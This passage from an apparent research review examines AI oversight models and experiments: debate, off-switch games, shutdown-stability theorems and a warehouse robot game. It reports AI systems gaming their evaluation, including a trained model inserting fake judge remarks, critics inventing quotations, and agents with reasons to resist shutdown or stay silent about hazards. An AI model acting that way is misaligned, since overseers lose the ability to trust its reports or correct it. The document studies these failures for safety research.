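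The paper proves that debates can settle every question in PSPACE while the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Questions that depend on every bit of a million-bit input need at least 20 bits. The paper gives "around 20" for any problem of that size, but its own upper bound can be higher. For example, checking a trillion operations could take 43 bits.

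Both numbers are tiny, but the judge in this model already knows how the computation is laid out and never misreads a bit. A person judging whether one sentence of a legal argument is sound may need to understand much of the rest. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power and tests on language models as open problems.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Experimenters need debaters who know more than the judge, and the easiest way to arrange this is to hide something from the judge. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only six pixels of each. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters chose them to support rival answers. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debaters could not lie about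 the pixels they showed.

Later experiments replaced the picture with a long story and the pixels with quotations. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters had the story and the judge did not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who did not have the story, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive helped further.

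*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained the debaters. Its judge, too, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. The study trained its judge to be well calibrated because the AI judge in an earlier experiment had sided with consultants about 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to.

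These results are good evidence that debaters can reveal hidden facts, but weaker evidence for the 2018 claim, which concerns a judge who lacks ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding the right quotation.

### When the judge lacks the skill

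A judge who sees the whole problem but still can't solve it is closer to the judge the theorem assumes. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with such judges in 2024 on tasks including mathematics, programming and logic, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Elasky and colleagues investigated what causes the difference. A proposer model answers a problem and argues for its answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the debate version, a critic agrees or disagrees with the proposer before the weaker model judges. The consultancy baseline leaves out the critic. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

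| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
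| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

A large gap in problem-solving skill doesn't guarantee a benefit. Debate helped the first pair, which differ by 8.5 points, but not the third, which differ by 13.2. (With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain was 7.3.) Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

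Where debate did help, the judge approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. Almost all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the theorem, by contrast, debate gets its power from many rounds, so these debates seem to have worked more like a second opinion.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 human participants on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experimenters arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not improve after a consultancy session (51.3 percent before, 48.8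 after). The rise is encouraging, though guessing would give 50 percent. They also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value for that change is 1.0, so it is not evidence of an effect.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop may be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly without the debates, which left little room for improvement.

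Using several judges might guard against one judge's blind spots. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no such method significantly helped the AI judges. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Oversight may succeed less often when the skill gap is wider. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four oversight games in 2025. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate in these games at a fixed skill gap, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

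### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AIs, so the most relevant experiments are those in which the debaters learn from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge scored each solution without a critic. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in either kind of training.

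Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6 percent for the baseline and 74.7 percent with debate. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The baseline model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell. One of its tricks was to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, which it did in about 90 percent of cases by the time training was 30 percent complete. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

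Only a restricted critic produced these gains. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

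The trained critics were not truthful in the way Irving and colleagues hoped debaters would be at equilibrium. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and a rebuttal round partly compensated for the weaker judge. The critic was always rewarded for a rejection, which explains much of this behavior. But when Kenton and colleagues ran a separate test that rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned slowly. The same model could learn to classify solutions accurately, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

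It is still unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested 28 questions, using best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for training. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no clear further gain. A rebuttal round helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples is much weaker optimisation than a long training run, and a fixed critic may work only until its opponent learns to get round it.

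*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the only one of these studies that tried to train prover-estimator debate itself. It used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories. The models learned little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, the prover's behaviour barely changed, and in a sample debate the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than an artefact of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes. In the main experiment, they updated the prover at most 20 times, once every five iterations. They say the result doesn't refute the theory, and they did not measure obfuscation.

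### What the experiments leave untested

The lesson that debate can help a less informed judge held up where capable debaters could reveal evidence that the judge could not see and that they could not fake. If the judge sees everything but lacks skill, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, the judge checks what the critic says, and something in training stops the critic from winning by other means. The 2018 theorem has none of these conditions because its judge cannot be misled about the final check.

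The theorem gets its broad scope from debaters splitting a large claim again and again until a single checkable step remains. The experiments with capable models do not test this mechanism, because their debates last only a few turns and do not require repeated splitting. The human debates of 2020 came closer but ran into obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou did split claims repeatedly, but with models too weak to do it coherently. So none of these studies shows whether trained debaters with limited computing power can defeat an argument that they know is wrong but cannot fault at any particular step.

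Mathematics and programming problems are convenient for such studies because experimenters can check the answers, but they are a poor fit for prover-estimator debate, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. A fairer test would train capable models to debate questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as whether a drug works. Some of the arguments would contain planted errors that neither debater could locate. The experimenters could then compare how often the prover wins with the flawed arguments and with sound ones.

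## How to judge a result from a simplified model

The table lists eight claims about oversight, each with the assumption that did most to support it.

| Claim | Simplified setting | Richer setting | Verdict | Assumption that carried the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that is unsure what the human wants lets her decide | One round, one AI, a human who never errs | Human error, repeated rounds, several AIs | Qualified | Her decision is reliable evidence of what is good for her |
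| A rational human can always have the final say | The AI has no private information | Each side knows something the other doesn't | Qualified | The AI knows nothing relevant that she doesn't |
| An AI won't warn an operator who wouldn't heed the warning | One round | Many rounds | Qualified | Her beliefs stay fixed |
| A learning agent can be indifferent to interruption | A small world, explored endlessly | Neural networks and language models | Qualified | The learning rule disregards imposed actions |
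| A helpful assistant never blocks its user's view | One person deciding alone | User and assistant each see part of the state | Overturned for single actions | She can ignore information she doesn't need |
| Enough comparisons reveal what people want | Raters see everything the AI did | Raters see a log or a summary | Qualified | Raters know what they are rating |
| Staying close to a trusted policy limits the damage | One decision, no extreme reward errors | Long tasks | Qualified | Today's action doesn't change tomorrow's situation |
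| Debate leads a weak judge to the right answer | Unlimited debaters, a judge who never errs | People and trained models | Qualified | Some debater can find any error |

None of the claims held up unchanged, and only one failed outright. In half the rows, the result depended on an assumption about what somebody knows or believes. Such assumptions will often fail in practice, because people tend to give an AI work that they don't want to follow in detail. The third claim is the only pessimistic one, and the richer setting improved the outcome there because an operator who sees the damage can learn from it.

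The verdict depends partly on how the claim is worded, because a broad claim nearly always needs a condition. If the claim in the last row were only that debaters can reveal facts the judge can't see, "confirmed" would be about right.

The eight cases are also not a random sample. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, point out that an economist who shows that a result breaks without a crucial assumption, such as rationality, can publish in the most prestigious journals. Surprising failures probably attract attention in AI safety too. Results also tend to end up as "qualified", because a theorist whose guarantee fails in a richer model can often add conditions until some version of it holds. The table is therefore a poor guide to how likely the next result is to survive, but the cases suggest some ways to test it.

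### Counterexamples and guarantees

One counterexample, however small, refutes a claim about every game of some kind, but a proof that covers only small games doesn't show whether the claim holds in larger ones.

The file example with private information has four payoffs and one round. A one-round game is a special case of a many-round game, so the example also refutes the claim that an AI in a many-round game should always wait for a rational user who shares its goals. The original off-switch theorem doesn't automatically extend to many-round games, because its proof covers only one round. In a game with a hundred rounds and only two possible replies, the AI had reason to disobey an order to shut down.

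A counterexample from a small game refutes a claim about a larger class of games only if that class includes the small game. If the assistant in the file example can tell the user which version the script suits, always waiting is optimal again. The original example is outside the class of games in which the AI can pass on everything it has seen, so it can't refute a claim about that class.

A designer who reads about a counterexample should look for a feature of the real system that would remove it. For example, an assistant that can send messages no longer has a reason to shorten the list of CUDA versions, but it still has a reason to mislabel a computer. The feature also has to work in practice. A coding agent has a chat window, but if its user reads only the first line of each message, the agent can't pass on everything it has seen.

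This test works badly for experiments. A study reporting that RLHF taught language models to mislead people looked like a counterexample to the hope that training on human approval makes models more truthful. Other researchers then found serious bugs in its training code. An experimental counterexample lacks the certainty of a proof, so a surprising failure needs replication before it refutes anything. Neither kind of counterexample shows how often the failure would occur.

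### When several models agree

Other fields have long relied on models known to be false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as one would like. He preferred to give up precision and study the same problem with several models, each simplified in a different way. If the models agreed, he called the shared result a robust theorem, because it depended relatively little on the details of any one model.

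In three different models, Levins found that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. His example of a fragile result is that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations. This follows from a standard growth equation, but adding predators can reverse it. If predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support and r is the breeding rate, so a higher r means a larger population.

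Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. If all are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. For example, every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population implies that the population is infinite.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, argued that a robust theorem is a conditional statement. A theorist finds a result that several models share, identifies the structure that produces it in each of them, and interprets that structure as something in the world. The theorem then states that, other things being equal, the result follows wherever the structure exists. Finally, the theorist investigates what would stop the structure from producing the result.

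Weisberg's main example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per prey animal is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b measures how efficiently predators turn food into offspring. With r = 0.5, m = 0.25 and b = 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. If the pesticide lowers r by 0.05 and raises m by 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.15, leaving more prey per predator. The formula changes if the prey have limited food, but the ratio still falls.

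On this account, agreement between models identifies a hypothesis but does not confirm it. Confirmation comes from evidence that the same kind of mathematics has already represented such systems successfully. Oversight theory has more of this evidence for some systems than for others. Maximising expected reward describes a Q-learning agent in a grid well, because engineers designed the algorithm to maximise it. It is a much less tested description of a language model that reads a shutdown request, so several theorems about reward maximisers can agree and still be weak evidence about the language model.

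Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, regard robustness as a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They argue that some false assumptions always remain, and that models built with the same tools are rarely independent. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer that no model is free of false assumptions, and that confidence can grow gradually as more of them turn out not to matter. They agree that varying one assumption while leaving other false ones in place is not enough. They also think it helps if other people vary the assumptions, since people with different training will try different ones and some will want the result to fail.

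The worry about independence applies strongly to models of oversight. Tong builds explicitly on CIRL, the off-switch game and the Oversight Game, and in nearly all the related models both players maximise an expected payoff. This overlap partly explains why the models give the same result, that an AI should wait only when the human's decision is informative enough.

The finding that the true reward rises and then falls under optimisation has better support. Researchers have seen it with best-of-n sampling, with reinforcement learning and in whole conversations, and it doesn't depend on anyone playing optimally. But the chatbot results from Gao and colleagues, and later from Laidlaw and colleagues, are still simplified because both groups used a larger reward model in place of people.

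### The assumption that does the work

Kuorikoski and colleagues sort a model's assumptions by role. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the theorist wants to understand. Galilean assumptions remove other influences, as when a physicist ignores friction. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the calculation possible. A result that depends on a tractability assumption is probably an artefact.

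Their main case is a model by the economist Paul Krugman, in which industry gathers in one region when transport is cheap, firms have market power and large-scale production is efficient. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts away like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this assumption with a cost proportional to distance, also changed how the model described consumers, and got the same main result.

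Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, is more doubtful about such models. She defends unrealistic assumptions that isolate a cause, as a good experiment does. But she argues that economists have few general principles to reason from, so they add a lot of extra structure to make a proof possible. She calls the resulting models over-constrained. Their conclusions may depend on the added structure, in which case we learn little about what the cause would do elsewhere.

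The off-switch game makes a substantial assumption that the human's decision is linked to her interests, a Galilean assumption that the AI can ask her questions without penalty, and a tractability assumption that beliefs are Gaussian. These classifications can change as people learn more. For example, the guarantee for several AIs overseen by a fallible human turned out to depend entirely on adding up the effects of their actions, which looks like a tractability assumption because it splits one hard problem into easy ones.

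A reader can find the assumption a result depends on by removing each one in turn and seeing which step of the proof fails. The reader can then ask whether anyone can check that assumption in the real system. The theorem on interruption depends on how the learning rule treats an imposed action, which an engineer can check by reading the code. The guarantee that an AI will defer to a rational human requires that the AI has seen nothing relevant that the human hasn't. An agent that has just read a codebase has seen such information, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

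This test gives little help with reward errors. A KL penalty can fail if errors are heavy-tailed, but the dangerous errors may be too rare to find by sampling. If one response in a million has an enormous error, a designer who scores 30,000 responses has a 3 percent chance of seeing one. A 95 percent chance would take about three million responses. The designer knows that the result depends on an assumption about how heavy-tailed the errors are, but can't tell whether that assumption holds. It is sensible to use a safeguard that doesn't depend on the assumption, such as a cap on the reward, although a cap has its own disadvantages.

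### Directions, thresholds and information

Levins thought that a theorist who gives up precision should state results as inequalities. The predator-prey models support this. The simplest one also predicts that both populations cycle regularly forever, and that the size of the cycles depends only on the starting populations. Slightly limiting the food supply in the model removes these cycles but doesn't change the direction of the pesticide's effect.

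In the off-switch game, suppose an AI's belief about the value of an action is Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 84. The AI waits for the human as long as β, a measure of how erratic she is, is at most 10.5. If the AI instead believes that the action is worth +5 with probability 84/85 and −80 with probability 1/85, the mean and variance are the same, but it stops waiting once β passes about 3.5. A designer who used the Gaussian formula for this second belief would set the limit about three times too high.

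Designers can rely on the direction of the effect without knowing the shape of the AI's belief. As β rises, the human refuses more of the good actions and allows more of the bad ones, so waiting becomes less valuable whatever mixture of the two the AI expects.

However, the direction of an effect is more trustworthy than a threshold only while the argument behind it still applies. In Dable-Heath and colleagues' two-agent model, a less rational human sometimes received more requests for supervision. The single-agent argument for the opposite result assumes that the other agent's behaviour stays fixed, but in this model that behaviour changed too.

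Claims that more information helps deserve particular suspicion. They need a proof of monotonicity, meaning that the quantity in question never falls when somebody learns more. Garber and colleagues prove this for the best joint payoff, but their examples show that more information can reduce deference.

The same caution applies to the result that the noisily rational user did better with a summary than with the full manual. Anyone who proposes to improve oversight by showing people more information should therefore specify what it is supposed to improve, and whether the improvement holds for users who misread or ignore some of the information.

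### Small changes

Some results hold under any small change in the numbers. If one option's expected payoff is higher than every other's by a margin m, the choice stays the same as long as each expected payoff changes by less than m/2. In the file example with private information, the best policy has an expected payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 for always waiting. Every payoff could shift by less than 0.375 and the assistant would still do best to run some scripts without asking, so this counterexample doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. By contrast, Carey's repaired shutdown button fails if avoiding it brings the AI even a trivial gain.

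A sequence of decisions is harder to judge, because small changes at each step can add up. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that shuts down in one Markov decision process also does so in a similar one. It marks certain states as safe, such as being switched off, and assumes the agent can't leave them.

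Their first theorem needs a way to measure similarity. The distance between two states combines the difference in their rewards with the distance between the states they lead to, taking whichever action makes the total largest:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of { c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) }

R is the reward, and P gives the probabilities of the next state. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the least total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. W is measured with d, so states count as close only if their futures are close too. Two decision processes are similar if every state in each has a near counterpart in the other.

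Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average, and that no unsafe state lies very close to a safe one. Then, by the theorem, in any sufficiently similar process, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average.

Gunter and colleagues show why the condition is necessary with an agent that "plays dead". They add a fake off state in which the agent earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning to activity at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor and c_T are both 0.9, and the fake state's reward and chance of return are both 0.001, then the fake state is at most 0.01 from the real off state. The agent still returns after 1,000 steps on average. Designers should also want to check this condition, because an overseer might confuse an off state with a convincing imitation. But in this construction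 every route to the real off state leads to the fake one instead, so no policy could shut down properly. The example is therefore better evidence that a tiny change can break an off switch than that an agent would choose to deceive.

The second theorem takes a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, and doesn't require it to be near-optimal. It bounds how quickly the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. With a single safe state, the fall per unit of change is at most

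(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. For an agent with one working state and a 1 percent chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.99 and the bound is 10,100.

Suppose the environment changes so that the agent has a 0.01 percent chance at each step of falling into a trap where it never shuts down. The change has size 0.0002, because one probability rises by 0.0001 and another falls by the same amount. The chance of eventual shutdown drops from 100 to about 99 percent. The bound allows a drop of 2.02, but a probability can't fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. For a language model, the measure of change also includes a term that grows with the number of states, which weakens the guarantee further.

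Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to use. They also consider near-optimal agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely, and point out that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist first. They warn that as models become more capable, they can better tell a test from real use. The two settings then look more different to the model, which weakens the second theorem's guarantee.

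These theorems are useful mainly because they show that a claim of stability must include a measure of similarity and a limit on the change. The additive result for several agents shows why the limit matters, since with many agents it still holds under a small departure from additivity but not a large one.

The KL penalty on long tasks fits badly because there is a dispute over how to measure the change between policies. In the example with the irreversible mistake, the two policies made nearly the same choices at each step but spent very different shares of the run in the damaged state. Whether that is a small change depends on whether one compares the policies' actions or the time they spend in each state.

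### Whether training reaches the optimum

Most of the theorems describe optimal behaviour or an equilibrium. A trained system may reach neither, or it may settle in an unsafe equilibrium like the one in the Oversight Game.

If a trained agent does badly in an experiment, that is weak evidence against a theorem about optimal play until somebody has tried better training, because the agent may not have learned to play optimally. In the Minecraft building task, every algorithm was trained on the same assistance game, but AssistanceZero built far more of the house than the best variant of PPO. Someone who had tried only PPO might have concluded that the theory of assistance games was wrong, when the problem was the learning method.

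A theorem that offers a guarantee needs training good enough to reach the optimum, but a theorem that warns of danger may not matter until training is that good. If the policy with the highest observed score hides its errors, as it can in Lang and colleagues' model, a weak training method that never finds this policy could be safer than a strong one. Today's models could therefore pass a test of such a warning and their successors fail it, even if the theorem and the reward stay the same.

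### Predictions for Tong's game in a changing world

Tong leaves open what happens when the robot's actions change the state of the warehouse and only the robot knows how. No one has yet worked out this version, which is a POMDP, so it is a fair case to try the tests on.

The basic failure should persist in the longer game, because the one-round game is a special case of it. A robot that knows of a hazard can still do best by staying silent if the operator wouldn't act on a warning, so no general theorem can guarantee that the robot will always speak up. Particular systems may avoid the problem, for instance if the robot can show the operator a picture of the broken bracket or drop the grasp by itself.

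The result for the warehouse in the example is less robust. The operator trusts the robot because she expects the grasp to be worth +49, which is small compared with payoffs in the hundreds. Suppose a toppled stack also blocked the aisle, and she knew that this caused later losses averaging more than about 163 for each grasp from a broken bracket. She would then oversee the next request. The region of silence would shrink but still include rarer hazards.

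The exact threshold for asking should not hold in richer settings. In one round, with an operator who understands warnings, the robot asks when b, its probability that she would want to stop a harmful grasp, is above 0.12. Suppose the same hazard lasts two rounds. Her first answer reveals what kind of operator she is, so in the second round the robot asks only if asking will help. The first question is then worthwhile if 840b − 100 + 740b is positive, so the threshold falls to 0.063. Lasting consequences can move the one-round threshold either way. It falls to 0.054 if a harmful grasp also blocks an aisle, at a further loss of 1,000, but rises to 0.42 if stopping the robot halts the line, at a loss of 600.

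One direction can already be proved for the longer game. If questions become more expensive, the best joint policy asks no more of them in total. Let n₁ be the expected discounted number of questions under the best policy at price c₁, and n₂ the number at a higher price c₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own price. Adding those two inequalities gives

(c₂ − c₁)(n₁ − n₂) ≥ 0

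so n₂ cannot exceed n₁. This needs a shared reward and optimal play, but nothing about what anyone sees or how the state changes. The robot might still ask more often in some particular situation.

Tong also found that the threshold doesn't depend on q, the operator's initial probability that the bracket is broken. This result probably won't hold in richer settings, because it relies on the robot seeing the bracket perfectly. Suppose the robot's sensor is right 90 percent of the time. If 30 percent of brackets are broken, a bracket that sets off the alarm has a 79 percent chance of being broken, and the robot should ask when b is above 0.17. If only 5 percent are broken, that chance falls to 32 percent. The grasp is then worth about +22 on average to the operator, so she would approve it even if she understood the warning perfectly, and the question would be wasted.

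Tong's proof that the team never needs to randomise should also hold for any fixed number of rounds. With a shared reward, the expected reward from choosing randomly between complete plans is the average of those plans' expected rewards, so the team can do at least as well by picking the best one.

The proposed remedy, a warning that the operator understands, is the hardest part to predict. In Tong's repeated game, the operator reacts to a question one round late. A robot that learns from her answers but expects her to react at once would see her approve the first harmful grasp, conclude that she doesn't mind the risk, and stop warning her. This failure can't occur in the one-round model, because the robot never has a chance to misread her. An experiment could test for it by delaying the human's response by one step and checking whether the AI stops asking questions.
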